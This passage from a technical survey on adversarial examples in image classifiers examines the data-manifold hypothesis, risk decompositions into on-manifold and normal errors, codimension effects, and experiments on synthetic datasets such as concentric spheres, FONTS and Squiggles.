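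Haldar and colleagues offer a different reason, which would hold even if the data were flat. The components that remain after the reduction still have very different variances, so the network still learns some of them much more slowly than others. Removing more components doesn't solve this if they help separate the classes. In the example with features a and b, the reduction would keep a and discard b, and no classifier could then tell the two classes apart where a lies between −1 and 1.

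### Adversarial training as data off the manifold

Both accounts explain why adversarial training with a ball attack should help. When x_j + δ replaces x_j, the gradient with respect to w_i is a multiple of x_j + δ, which has a normal component whenever δ does. The normal weights are therefore no longer frozen, and training changes them to reduce the loss on the perturbed examples.

In Haldar and colleagues' framework, the perturbations spread the data by up to ε in the low-variance directions. This raises the curvature in those directions, so the network learns them faster. In their earlier paper on the dimension gap, they observe that the perturbed data fill the tube around the manifold, which leaves no normal directions. They also suggest that this is why adversarial training needs so many more examples, since a 3,072-dimensional region is much harder to cover than a 20-dimensional surface.

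## Theory: how on-manifold and off-manifold errors add up to the loss in a ball

The ball around an input contains other points on the data manifold, points reached by moving only in normal directions, and far more points reached by combining both kinds of movement. Adding the error rate of an attack along the manifold to that of an attack in normal directions can give a total far below the adversarial loss. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves this and identifies the missing term.

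### Four risks and their sum

Zhang and colleagues use a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so an average loss is simply a share of inputs, which they call a risk. They consider two classes and measure distance in the L2 norm. For an input x with label y and a radius ε, they define:

- standard risk: the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation;
- in-manifold risk: the share for which some manifold point within distance ε gets a label other than y;
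- normal risk: the share for which some perturbation in a purely normal direction, of length at most ε, gives a label other than y;
- ball risk (their "adversarial risk"): the share for which some point anywhere in the ball gets a label other than y.

Ball risk is 1 minus the robust accuracy under a perfect attack. It is at least as large as the in-manifold risk and the normal risk at the same radius, because an attacker with the whole ball available can also make the restricted moves. The main theorem bounds it from above:

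ball risk(ε) ≤ standard risk + normal risk(ε) + in-manifold risk(2ε) + nearby normal risk(ε)

The nearby normal risk covers inputs that meet three conditions. No normal perturbation of the input causes an error, the classifier correctly labels every manifold point within 2ε of it, and at one of those points a normal perturbation of length at most ε changes the classifier's output.

### Projecting the perturbed point back

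To prove the bound, suppose that the classifier makes an error at a point x′ within distance ε of x. There are four cases:

1. x′ is x itself. The input counts towards the standard risk.
2. x′ lies in a normal direction from x. The input counts towards the normal risk.
3. x′ lies in some other direction, and the classifier also mislabels x″, the manifold point nearest to x′. The input counts towards the in-manifold risk.
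4. x′ lies in some other direction, and the classifier labels x″ correctly. The step from x″ to x′ is normal to the manifold and changes the label, so x has a neighbour with a normal error. Unless x already counts towards another risk, it counts towards the nearby normal risk.

Every error in the ball falls under one of these cases, so the four risks add up to at least the ball risk.

The radius 2ε comes from the triangle inequality, by which a direct path is never longer than a detour:

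|x − x″| ≤ |x − x′| + |x′ − x″| ≤ ε + ε

The distance from x to x′ is at most ε by assumption. The distance from x′ to x″ can't be larger, because x is also on the manifold and x″ is the manifold point nearest to x′.

The 2ε bound is often larger than necessary. On a flat manifold, projection never increases distances, so x″ is within ε of x. On a circle of radius 1 with ε = 0.3, x″ is at most 0.304 from x. The full 2ε is needed where two sheets of the manifold face each other and a step of ε from one sheet ends halfway to the other.

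The theorem excludes such cases by requiring ε to be small enough that every point within ε of the manifold has only one nearest point on it. This holds when ε is smaller than the reach, which *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) defines as the distance from the manifold to the closest points that have more than one nearest neighbour on it. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. A flat plane has infinite reach. Sharp bends and sheets that nearly touch make the reach small.

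Zhang and colleagues also proved that if the normal risk is exactly zero, the nearby normal risk is zero too. By continuity, a normal error above one manifold point would extend to a small patch around it, and inputs from that patch would make the normal risk positive. They suggest that training against normal perturbations alone might therefore improve robustness without reducing accuracy. Their own counterexample shows that the zero-risk result can fail when the normal risk is small but not zero.

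### Small partial risks and a total ball risk

Suppose the data fill the interval from 0 to 1 on the horizontal axis of a plane and all have the same label. The classifier is correct on the interval and in a region around it. Above the interval, the decision boundary runs at height 1, except over n gaps, where it dips to height ε/2. The boundary below the interval is the mirror image of the one above. Each gap is 1/n² wide, and the n + 1 segments between and beside the gaps are each (n − 1)/(n(n + 1)) wide.

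With ε = 0.1 and n = 10, the gaps are each 0.01 wide and make up 10% of the interval, the other segments are each 0.082 wide, and the dips come down to height 0.05. The classifier labels the whole interval correctly, so the standard risk and the in-manifold risk are zero. An attacker who can only move vertically succeeds from inside a gap, where the boundary is 0.05 away, and fails everywhere else, where it is 1 away, so the normal risk is 10%.

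An attacker who can move diagonally needs 0.05 of height to reach a dip, which leaves a sideways movement of

√(0.1² − 0.05²) ≈ 0.087

No point of the interval is more than 0.082 from a gap, so this attacker succeeds from every input.

| Risk at ε = 0.1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 0% |
| In-manifold, radius 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Normal | 10% | 1% |
| Nearby normal | 90% | 99% |
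| Ball | 100% | 100% |

(The published proof gives 100% for every n above 1/(√3·ε), which is 5.8 here. It overlooks that the two outermost segments have a gap on only one side. At ε = 0.1 the result holds from n = 10.)

Attacks restricted to the manifold would find no errors, and attacks restricted to normal perturbations would, at n = 100, find errors for one input in a hundred. An attack that searches the whole ball would still fool the classifier on every input. Perturbations along the manifold and purely normal perturbations make up only a small part of the ball, so a classifier can be nearly perfect on both and still fail elsewhere in the ball.

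On a manifold with many dimensions, the gaps would not have to be narrow. Suppose a dip lies over a round patch of a flat 20-dimensional manifold, with a radius of 0.087, the distance the attacker can move sideways. A normal attack succeeds only from inside the patch, but a ball attack succeeds from anywhere within twice that radius of the centre, a region with 2²⁰, or about a million, times the volume. Szegedy and colleagues' rare "pockets" could affect almost every input in this way.

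### Errors and real changes of class

Unlike the definition of on-manifold adversarial examples used by Stutz and colleagues, the in-manifold risk keeps the label y fixed even for manifold points that belong to another class. A perfect classifier therefore has a positive in-manifold risk whenever two classes are close enough together.

Zhang and colleagues ran experiments on a circle of radius 1, with one label for the left half and another for the right. At ε = 0.3, a network trained on normal perturbations had zero standard risk, zero normal risk, an in-manifold risk of 40% at radius 0.6, and a ball risk of 19.8%. The bound held, but it was about twice the ball risk because it uses in-manifold risk at the doubled radius. A perfect classifier, whose boundary is the vertical line through the centre, would have a ball risk of 19.4%, because that share of the circle lies within 0.3 of the line.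 Nearly all of the measured ball risk therefore came from inputs close to the true class boundary.

### The decomposition on real images

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness*, tested the bound on MNIST, FashionMNIST and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. For each dataset, they trained an ordinary classifier and an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. They used the autoencoder's outputs to approximate the manifold, then searched for errors along estimated tangent directions, in normal directions and in the whole L2 ball. The radius was 1.5 for MNIST and FashionMNIST and 0.25 for SVHN.

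| Dataset | Standard | In-manifold | Normal | Sum of the three | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.8% | 7.0% | 51.1% | 58.9% | 85.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 5.2% | 10.5% | 86.5% | 102.2% | 98.0% |
| SVHN | 3.3% | 17.2% | 47.8% | 68.2% | 55.0% |

Zhang and colleagues had no way to compute the nearby normal risk. On SVHN, the other three risks already add up to more than the ball risk. On FashionMNIST they add up to more than 100%, so the bound gives no information. On MNIST their sum is 27 percentage points below the ball risk. They suggest that the nearby normal risk may be large, or that their restricted attacks may have missed errors. The first explanation would mean that real networks have something like the dips in the counterexample, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

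The gap could also arise because real images don't meet the theorem's assumptions. The radius of 1.5 may exceed the reach of the MNIST manifold. Goodfellow's images of a 4 and a 9 were 2.83 apart. If 4s and 9s lie on separate manifolds, some point on the line between the two images is the same distance from both manifolds. That distance is at most 1.41, so the reach is too. This doesn't invalidate the upper bound, because the four cases work with any nearest manifold point, even if there are several.

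Edges are a more serious problem because the step from the nearest manifold point to x′ need not be normal there, so the fourth case of the proof can fail. Koulakis and Seibold built a dataset of simple shapes whose manifold has edges because the shapes' size and position vary between fixed limits, and photographs probably have similar limits.

Koulakis and Seibold note that reach and curvature are rarely observable in realistic data, and their method works only for image families with up to four or five known dimensions. *Inference for Dispersion and Curvature of Random Objects* (2025) reports positive curvature for all ten MNIST digit classes, so the flat case seems to be an idealisation. If data vary a little in every direction, as in the later theory of Haldar and colleagues, then strictly speaking there are no normal directions, and the split between in-manifold and normal risk depends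 on how much variation one ignores.

### Classifying the nearest manifold point

Both normal terms in the bound would disappear if the classifier ignored movement normal to the manifold. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) analyses a way to build such a classifier from any classifier f. The new classifier gives each input the label that f gives to the nearest point on the manifold, so it agrees with f everywhere on the manifold.

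For a manifold point x, let r_in be the distance to the closest manifold point that f labels differently, and let r_ball be the length of the shortest perturbation of any kind that changes the new classifier's output. Then

r_ball ≥ r_in / 2

The proof uses the same triangle as before. If moving from x to x′ changes the output, then f gives x″, the manifold point nearest to x′, a different label from x. So x″ is at least r_in away from x. Since x″ is at most twice as far from x as x′ is, x′ must be at least r_in/2 away from x. The argument works for any norm, as long as "nearest" is measured in that norm, and requires no assumption about reach or curvature. In the counterexample above, projecting every perturbed point onto the interval would reduce the ball risk from 100% to zero.

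In general, no classifier can improve on the factor of one half. If two parallel sheets of different classes are 2 apart, r_in is 2, but any boundary between them comes within 1 of at least one sheet.

To compare the two distances, Fawzi and colleagues used a generator with a 100-dimensional latent code as the manifold and attacked images it generated. They divided each distance by the average L2 norm of an image and reported the 25th percentile. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, this was 0.59% along the manifold and 0.020% in the whole space, a ratio of about 30. Adversarial training with a ball attack reduced the ratio to about 4. On SVHN, the ratio was 8.5 for a small network and 2.2 for a much deeper one.

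If the measured 0.59% is right, projection would guarantee the wide residual network about 0.3% in the whole space, 15 times what it had. But the guarantee requires an accurate projection. These images came from the generator, so they lay exactly on its manifold, whereas a real photograph does not. If the closest output of the generator is at distance δ from the photograph, following the same triangle with the extra step gives

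r_ball ≥ r_in / 2 − δ

where r_in is now measured from the generator's output. With r_in at 0.59%, nothing is left of the guarantee once δ reaches 0.3% of the image's length, so the generator would have to reproduce photographs almost perfectly. Defences that use projection also have to search for the nearest output, and the search can stop at a worse one.

Even a perfect projection can't make a classifier more robust than it is on the manifold, and Fawzi and colleagues also proved a limit there. Suppose a generator draws its latent code from a standard normal distribution, and any classifier gives each of two labels to half of the outputs. A step of length 2 in latent space is then enough to change the label of about 95% of outputs. This is a fifth of the length of a typical code with 100 numbers. Some of these steps lead to images that really belong to the other class, so not all of them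 are errors. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding result in image space was that a change of 10% of an image's length is enough to change the label of a quarter of the images. The networks they tested were much less robust than this limit allows, so it does not explain their weakness.

### Codimension

Projection requires knowing the manifold, but a training algorithm only has samples from it. Gilmer and colleagues had already found on-manifold errors with thinly sampled spheres, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell studied what can go wrong when samples cover the manifold densely, to isolate the effect of codimension.

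In one experiment, the two classes were circles of radius 1 and 3 in the same plane, with 1,000 training points on each. The codimension, which is the number of directions normal to the data, ranged up to 500. Networks trained without an attack became steadily less robust as the codimension grew. A single-step gradient attack produced perturbations of length 1, and the share of them within 10° of the normal directions was 88% at codimension 1 and 93% at codimension 500.

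These angles are weaker evidence than they seem, because attacks on even the best possible classifier would point in a normal direction. The shortest way from one circle to the other is along the radius, which is normal to both. The loss of robustness as dimensions are added is stronger evidence, because the distance between the circles stays the same.

### The trade-off between norms

The best boundary also depends on the norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define the decision axis as the set of points that are equally close to two classes and no closer to any other. For concentric spheres of radius 1 and 3 in d dimensions, the decision axis under L2 is the sphere of radius 2, which is at distance 1 from all the data.

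To find the axis under L∞, they grow a cube that touches the inner sphere at its pole, the point (0, …, 0, 1), until its outer corners touch the outer sphere. The cube's centre is then on the axis. Its half-width Δ satisfies

(d + 3)Δ² + 4Δ = 8

which gives Δ ≈ 0.050 for d = 3,072. The L∞ axis therefore passes within an L2 distance of 0.05 of the pole, 20 times closer than the sphere of radius 2. In return, the L∞ distance from the pole to the boundary rises only from 0.031 to 0.050.

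Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that no single boundary can be optimally robust under all norms. In this example, that is true at individual points such as the pole, but not in the worst case. Along the diagonal, the spheres are only 2/√d apart under L∞, so no boundary can be more than 1/√d, or 0.018, from all the data under that norm. The sphere of radius 2 reaches this maximum.

Real networks show a conflict between norms. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite tests by Schott and colleagues in which the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained with an L∞ ball attack, fell to 35% under L2 attacks. Schott and colleagues called this overfitting to one norm, whereas Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider it the expected result of learning a boundary suited to L∞. The tests are consistent with both descriptions, and they don't show that no network can be robust to both kinds of attack.

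### How little of the tube the training balls cover

Adversarial training with a ball attack trains the model only on points inside balls around the training points, but robustness on new data requires correct labels throughout the tube around the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the balls can fill a tiny fraction of the tube's volume even when they cover the whole manifold.

Their example has two parallel squares with sides of 20, one for each class, at a distance of 2. A grid of 450 training points puts every point of the squares within distance 1 of a training point. The volume of the balls of radius 1 is at most 450 times the volume of one ball, and the volume of the tube is at least the total area of the squares, 800, times the volume of a ball in the normal directions. For two-dimensional squares in d dimensions, the ratio simplifies to

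share covered ≤ (2π/d) × (450/800) ≈ 3.5/d

This is at most 29% at codimension 10 and at most 0.7% at codimension 500, where covering the tube would take at least 64,000 balls.

This is because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. At codimension 500, half of the tube's volume is more than 0.9986 away from the squares. A ball of radius 1 contains such a point only if the ball's centre is within about 0.05 of the point's projection onto the squares, but neighbouring training points are 1.41 apart.

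For a manifold of dimension k, the covered share contains the factor (2π/(d − k))^(k/2), which is about 10⁻²⁷ for 20-dimensional data in the space of CIFAR-10 images. Real training sets don't cover the manifold densely either. In 20 dimensions, halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes about a million times as many examples.

The theorem concerns an algorithm that guarantees correct labels only inside the balls. Neural networks generalise, so the theorem does not prove that adversarial training fails. In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, a network trained with a ball attack on the two squares had an accuracy, averaged over a range of perturbation sizes, of 0.94 at codimension 10 and 0.87 at codimension 500, although at codimension 500 the balls covered at most 0.7% of the tube. The test points were at the centres of the grid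 squares, exactly 1 from the nearest training points, so any normal perturbation took them outside every ball. High codimension reduced robustness, but far less than the loss of coverage would suggest.

### Nearest neighbours and Voronoi cells

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, needs fewer samples for the same guarantee. Consider a point at height ε above one square, on the side facing the other, and let δ be the sideways distance to its nearest training point. The point is then √(ε² + δ²) from that training point. A training ball of radius 1 contains the point if this distance is at most 1, which requires δ ≤ √(1 − ε²). The nearest-neighbour label is right if this distance is less than 2 − ε, the point's distance to the other square, which holds for δ < 2√(1 − ε).

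At ε = 0.5, these limits are 0.87 and 1.41. The number of samples needed grows as (1/δ)^k, so for flat 20-dimensional data the balls would need about 18,000 times as many samples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the factor is at least 2^(k/2) for every ε below 1.

On MNIST, adversarial examples designed to fool an adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy to 0% at an L∞ radius of 0.5, while nearest neighbours kept 78% accuracy on the same examples. An attack designed for nearest neighbours fooled that classifier too, with images that began to look like digits of the other class.

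Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's 2019 paper applies this idea to adversarial training. The attack searches the Voronoi cell of each training example, the region closer to that example than to any other, instead of a ball. When samples are dense, the cells are long in the normal directions, so together they fill the tube. In practice, the attack only had to stay closer to its own example than to examples of other classes. On the two squares at codimension 500, training this way raised the average accuracy from 0.87 to 0.92.

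On MNIST, the network trained on Voronoi cells kept 76.3% accuracy at radius 0.4, compared with 2.6% for Mądry and colleagues' network, which was trained for radius 0.3. This gain may not all be desirable, because Tramèr and colleagues found that perturbations of that size can change the label people give to a digit. On CIFAR-10, both methods had an average accuracy of 0.29. The tests used only two gradient attacks, so the true accuracies may be lower.

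The tie suggests that, for photographs, either uncovered volume is not the main obstacle or Voronoi cells are a poor remedy for it. The cells follow the manifold only if the training examples are dense, and 50,000 photographs are very few for a manifold of about 20 dimensions.

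## Experiments on data whose manifold is known exactly

Nobody has a formula for the set of natural photographs, so researchers who experiment on photographs can only estimate whether a perturbed image still lies on the data manifold. Three research groups avoided this problem by generating data from formulas that define the manifold exactly.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used points on two spheres. Stutz and colleagues used printed letters, and Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used drawings of curves. The three manifolds take up very different shares of the directions around an input:

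| Dataset | Input coordinates | Manifold dimension | Tangent share of a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 500 | 499 | 99.8% |
| Letters (FONTS) | 784 | 6 | 0.8% |
| Curves (Squiggles) | 3,600 | at most 200 | at most 5.6% |

The last column gives the average share of squared length, as in the earlier calculation for CIFAR-10, where it was 0.65%.

### Errors on two concentric spheres

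Gilmer and colleagues drew points with equal probability from two spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and trained networks to tell which sphere a point came from. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and saw 50 million different points during training. It then classified 20 million new points without error.

"Adversarial Spheres" attacks a classifier trained to tell two concentric spheres apart, using a version of PGD that stays on the manifold. After each gradient step, the attack rescales the point to its original length, which puts it back on its sphere, so the true label never changes. From random points on the inner sphere, the nearest error the attack found was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

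An ordinary network can therefore have adversarial examples on the data manifold, close to most points, even if random testing would almost never find them. This rules out the off-manifold hypothesis as an explanation of every adversarial example, but it is weak evidence about photographs. The spheres have codimension 1, so at any point 499 of the 500 directions run along the manifold and only the radial direction is normal to it. The mechanisms that leave a classifier undetermined in thousands of normal directions can have almost no effect here.

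The errors also depended on the dimension. Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in 10 to 100 dimensions. Below 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors after enough training, though this does not prove there were none. At 100, the average distance to an error levelled off at about 0.7.

### Why rare errors can be close to most points

Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on how far away the errors can be. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is approximately normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√n, which is 0.045 for n = 500. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. By a theorem from geometry, the average distance to an error is greatest if the errors form a cap, meaning all points whose first coordinate is above some threshold. A cap that holds 1% of the sphere starts 2.33 standard deviations above zero, at

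2.33 × 0.045 ≈ 0.104

A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so it only has to move about 0.10 to reach the cap. Any other arrangement of the errors puts them closer on average. In general, if μ is the share of the sphere that the classifier gets wrong,

average distance to an error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a share μ in the upper tail. The limit applies to every classifier, however it was built or trained. It also rises very slowly as errors become rarer. To double the distance from 0.10 to 0.21, the error rate has to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

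Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs to see how close real networks come to the limit. The training sets ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Whenever a network made enough errors for its error rate to be measured, its average distance to an error was close to the maximum possible at that rate. This was true of a network with 29 million parameters and of a much simpler one. On this dataset, the networks could not have become much more robust without making fewer errors.

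The limit is much looser in low dimensions. For a sphere in 20 dimensions, a 1% error rate allows an average distance to the nearest error of roughly 2.33/√20, or 0.52, which is five times as far. If the manifold of photographs has about 20 dimensions, as the estimates for CIFAR-10 suggest, most images need not be close to an on-manifold error even when the error rate is low.

Ordinary networks trained on MNIST are far less robust than their error rates would allow. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a set of errors that would be rare but far from typical images, and took all images beyond a threshold along the leading principal component. This set held 1% of the images, and the average L2 distance to it was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance to its nearest error was only 1.3. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained with a ball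 attack had a higher error rate, 1.4%, but an average distance of about 5.0.

### Wrong coefficients that average out

A simpler network shows how a classifier can be right on almost every point and still have errors nearby. Gilmer and colleagues built a "quadratic network" that squares the values in its hidden layer. After a suitable rotation of the input, its score can be written as

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

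and it chooses the outer sphere when the score is positive. A point of the inner sphere that lies exactly on axis i has the score αᵢ − 1, so the network gets it wrong if αᵢ is above 1. In the same way, there are errors on the outer sphere if any αᵢ is below 1/1.3², or about 0.59. The network is perfect only if all 500 coefficients are between these values.

With unlimited data, training found a perfect solution. After training on one million points, more than 300 of the network's 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range, but it made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point's squared length is spread almost evenly over the axes, so its score depends on the average coefficient, and errors in individual coefficients cancel out.

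Suppose half the coefficients are 0.5 and the other half are 1.09, so every one is wrong. Their average is about 0.8, which is a good value for telling the spheres apart. The normal approximation used by Gilmer and colleagues gives an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁹ on the inner sphere. But a typical inner point has to move only 0.38 along the sphere, towards the axes with the larger coefficients, before the network misclassifies it.

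In another experiment, Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network from a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss on test points kept falling, while the worst loss on the manifold rose sharply. After 1,000 steps, the attack could find errors again. Cross-entropy falls as the network becomes more confident on typical points, and training increased that confidence by moving some coefficients out of the range required for a perfect solution.

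### Letters with six adjustable parameters

Stutz and colleagues built a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold has far fewer dimensions than the input space, as is thought to be true of photographs. They applied 112 random transformations to each of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, producing 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels. Six numbers describe each transformation: two for position, two for shear (slanting), one for size and one for rotation. For a given letter and font, the manifold is the set of images that these six numbers can produce.

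The image is a differentiable function of the six numbers, so a latent attack can use the gradient of the loss with respect to them. The attack changes the transformation but not the letter or the font, so the true label is known. Stutz and colleagues compared this attack with a ball attack, giving both an L-infinity radius of 0.3.

In the ball attack, the radius of 0.3 is the largest change to a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. In the latent attack, it is the largest change to a coordinate of the latent code. Stutz (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, illustrates a latent attack on a learned manifold in which a change of 0.16 to the code altered a pixel by 0.99, which puts the image far outside the ball. The in-manifold risk in the bound of Zhang and colleagues only counts manifold points close to the input, so the success rate of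 the latent attack does not measure it. A classifier can have no errors in the ball and still be vulnerable to the latent attack.

### How far ball attacks leave the manifold

For each adversarial example that the ball attack produced on FONTS, Stutz and colleagues searched for the nearest image of the same letter in the same font. This was almost always the original image, so the distance from the adversarial example to the manifold was about equal to the length of the perturbation. The perturbation was therefore almost perpendicular to the manifold.

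This establishes that the ball attacks went off the manifold, but the angle is weak evidence that they avoided tangent directions. With 6 tangent directions out of 784, a random perturbation has only 0.8% of its squared length along the manifold and makes an angle of about 85° with it. Showing that the attacks avoided tangent directions would require finding a tangent share below 0.8%, and a search for the nearest image is too coarse for that.

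Stutz and colleagues make the same theoretical argument as Carbone and colleagues, that a loss which is constant along the manifold has no gradient along it. This argument applies to well-trained networks, but a network trained on a few hundred images still has a test error well above zero, and its loss is not constant along the manifold.

For datasets whose manifold has no known formula, the manifold near each image was approximated by the flat subspace through its 50 nearest neighbours. On EMNIST handwritten digits and FashionMNIST, examples from ball attacks were again clearly further from the manifold than test images. Examples from latent attacks were close to it, and with a good generator their distances were hard to distinguish from those of test images.

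### Test error and attack success as training data grow

The main experiment varied the training set from 250 to 40,000 images. For each size, Stutz and colleagues trained five small convolutional networks and averaged the results. They measured an attack's success rate as the share of correctly classified test images that the attack could alter to make the network misclassify them, so a high test error does not automatically raise the rate.

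Training on more images lowered both the test error on FONTS and the success rate of the latent attack, but barely changed the success rate of the ball attack. This agrees with the theorem of Melamed and colleagues, whose bound on the normal slope does not depend on the number of training examples. The added images show only letters, so they do not train the network's response to specks that no letter contains.

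Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, repeated the experiment with other networks and attacks. The ball attack succeeded on nearly 100% of images for fully connected networks, whatever their test error, unless the network had been trained on such attacks. The overall pattern was the same for two larger convolutional designs and for two L2 attacks. It was weaker for adversarial examples transferred from another network, which often succeeded on 10% of images or fewer and so left little variation to explain.

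The results also bear on whether accuracy and robustness conflict. Tsipras and colleagues had argued that they must, using an artificial dataset on which no classifier can have both. One of its features is normally distributed around 3 for one class and around −3 for the other, and the attacker may shift it by 6. Stutz and colleagues reply that the other label is more probable after such a shift, so the shifted input is not an adversarial example under their definition. As they acknowledge, the disagreement is about definitions. The usual adversarial loss keeps the original label, so it would still count the shifted input as an error.

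### Learned manifolds and training on latent attacks

Stutz and colleagues had to learn the manifold for EMNIST, FashionMNIST and CelebA. They trained a separate generator for each class, so that the outputs would keep their label, and ran the latent attack on each generator's ten-number code. On EMNIST digits, the latent attack's success was again closely related to test error. The relation was weaker on FashionMNIST, where the generated images were less like real mistakes. On CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs that they classified as men or women, the generator clearly limited the quality of the attacks.

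They also trained networks on the latent attack. On FONTS, where the attack used the true manifold, this reduced the test error. The attack finds transformations that the network handles badly, even rare ones, and training then includes them with the right label. Random changes to the latent code did not have the same benefit, so the gain did not come only from seeing more images. Training on latent attacks did not improve robustness to ball attacks.

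With a learned manifold, the benefit depends on the generator. When Stutz and colleagues used one generator for all classes, they reduced the latent radius to 0.1 to keep labels from changing. Some perturbed images still changed class, and test error on FONTS and EMNIST was slightly higher than with ordinary training.

Training on ball attacks had the opposite effect on FONTS. It made the networks more robust to those attacks but the letters harder to learn. A weaker version, which stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, gave lower test error but less robustness. Stutz and colleagues think a network can be both accurate and robust, but that it needs more training data.

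### Curves that may cross themselves

In FONTS, each letter has its own surfaces, so no path along the manifold leads from one class to another. Kindermans and Staats wanted classes that meet so they could measure how difficult each image is. Each image in their Squiggles dataset is a 60×60-pixel greyscale drawing of a single curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself.

A latent code of 1,200 numbers sets the amplitudes, frequencies and phases of 300 sine waves, which add up to a curve. The generator computes 100 points along the curve and draws the image from them. Since the image depends only on those 100 pairs of coordinates, the manifold has at most 200 dimensions. A geometry program computes the true label of any image on the manifold by checking the same 100 points for a crossing.

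Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, on 66 million images, about 55 times as many as ImageNet contains, without repeating any. The network reached 98.75% accuracy on new images. A ball attack with an L2 radius of 0.15, at which the changes are very hard to see, reduced this to 12.86%. Training on this much correctly labelled data therefore did not make the network robust to ball attacks.

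The latent attack was far less effective. Kindermans and Staats tried nine L2 radii from 0.01875 to 4.8 and recomputed the true label after every attack. The most damaging radius, 0.075, left an accuracy of 94.8%. Accuracy rose again at larger radii because the attack pushes an image away from its original label. A large enough change moves the curve across the true boundary, where the network's new answer is correct, and often well past it to a curve that is easy to classify.

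The 94.8% is probably somewhat higher than the true worst-case accuracy. PGD increased the loss for the original label because the geometry program that computes the true label has no gradient. An attack that stopped just short of the true boundary could find errors that this one missed, but it would have to find many more to approach the network's 87% error rate under the ball attack.

### Which errors are near the true boundary

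Kindermans and Staats estimated an image's difficulty by measuring how far its latent code has to move before the true label changes. They moved the code with PGD, using gradients from a network trained on a different family of curves so that the measurement would not share the tested network's mistakes. Of the nine radii they tried, the smallest that changed the true label is an upper bound on the distance.

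By this estimate, 6% of all images were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 53% of the images that the network misclassified without any attack. In many of those misclassified images, the crossing is hard for a person to spot. Errors from the latent attack were also closer to the boundary than typical images, though not as close as the errors made without an attack. Errors from the ball attack were no closer than images in general, and many showed an obvious crossing.

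The network failed on almost anything off the manifold, but its failures on the manifold were mostly on drawings that are nearly ambiguous, which explains the word "excusable" in the paper's title.

### Training with Gaussian noise

If ball attacks succeed because they leave the manifold, they should fail once the training data cover the surrounding region. Kindermans and Staats tested this by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel during training. Accuracy under the ball attack of radius 0.15 rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. Most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary, as ordinary mistakes are.

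The noise has an expected L2 norm of 0.08 × √3,600 = 4.8, which is 32 times the attack's radius of 0.15. The ratio needs to be large because noise spreads over all 3,600 directions, while an attack concentrates on one. In any single direction the noise has a standard deviation of 0.08, so an attack moves the image by less than two standard deviations, which is within the range covered in training.

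Stutz and colleagues found that training on randomly perturbed images was not effective, but their random perturbations were no larger than those allowed in their attack. If each pixel changes independently by at most 0.3, the standard deviation in any one direction is at most 0.3. The attack can change all 784 pixels by 0.3, so it can move up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 in the direction it chooses. Random noise with the same limit per pixel hardly ever reaches the points that the attack finds.

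According to Kindermans and Staats, the off-manifold hypothesis explains 92% of the successful ball attacks, because noise training prevented that share. This measure is indirect, since the noise also moves images along the manifold and changes what the network learns in general. However, at least 94% of the noise's squared length is normal to the manifold, so noise training most likely helped by removing the network's vulnerability in normal directions. They also split the attacks on the noise-trained network into on-manifold and off-manifold components, and found that the off-manifold component still caused most of the damage, even though the changes were now concentrated around meaningful parts of the curve.

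They then drew the curves at 120 by 120 pixels, which quadruples the ambient dimension but leaves the manifold's dimension unchanged.

| Training and attack | 60 × 60 pixels | 120 × 120 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 98.75% | 99.59% |
| Ordinary training, strongest latent attack | 94.8% | 98.62% |
| Noise training, ball attack, radius 0.15 | 92.84% | 96.50% |
| Noise training, ball attack, same change per pixel | 92.84% | 88.52% |

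The sharper images made the ordinary network more accurate and more robust on the manifold, but less robust to ball attacks. Noise training was still effective, but the noise-trained network did worse than its low-resolution counterpart when an attack of radius 0.30 was scaled to change each pixel by the same amount as before, which doubles its L2 norm in the larger image. Kindermans and Staats do not expect the defence to work at every resolution, because the volume that noise must cover grows exponentially.

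### Whether on-manifold robustness is generalisation

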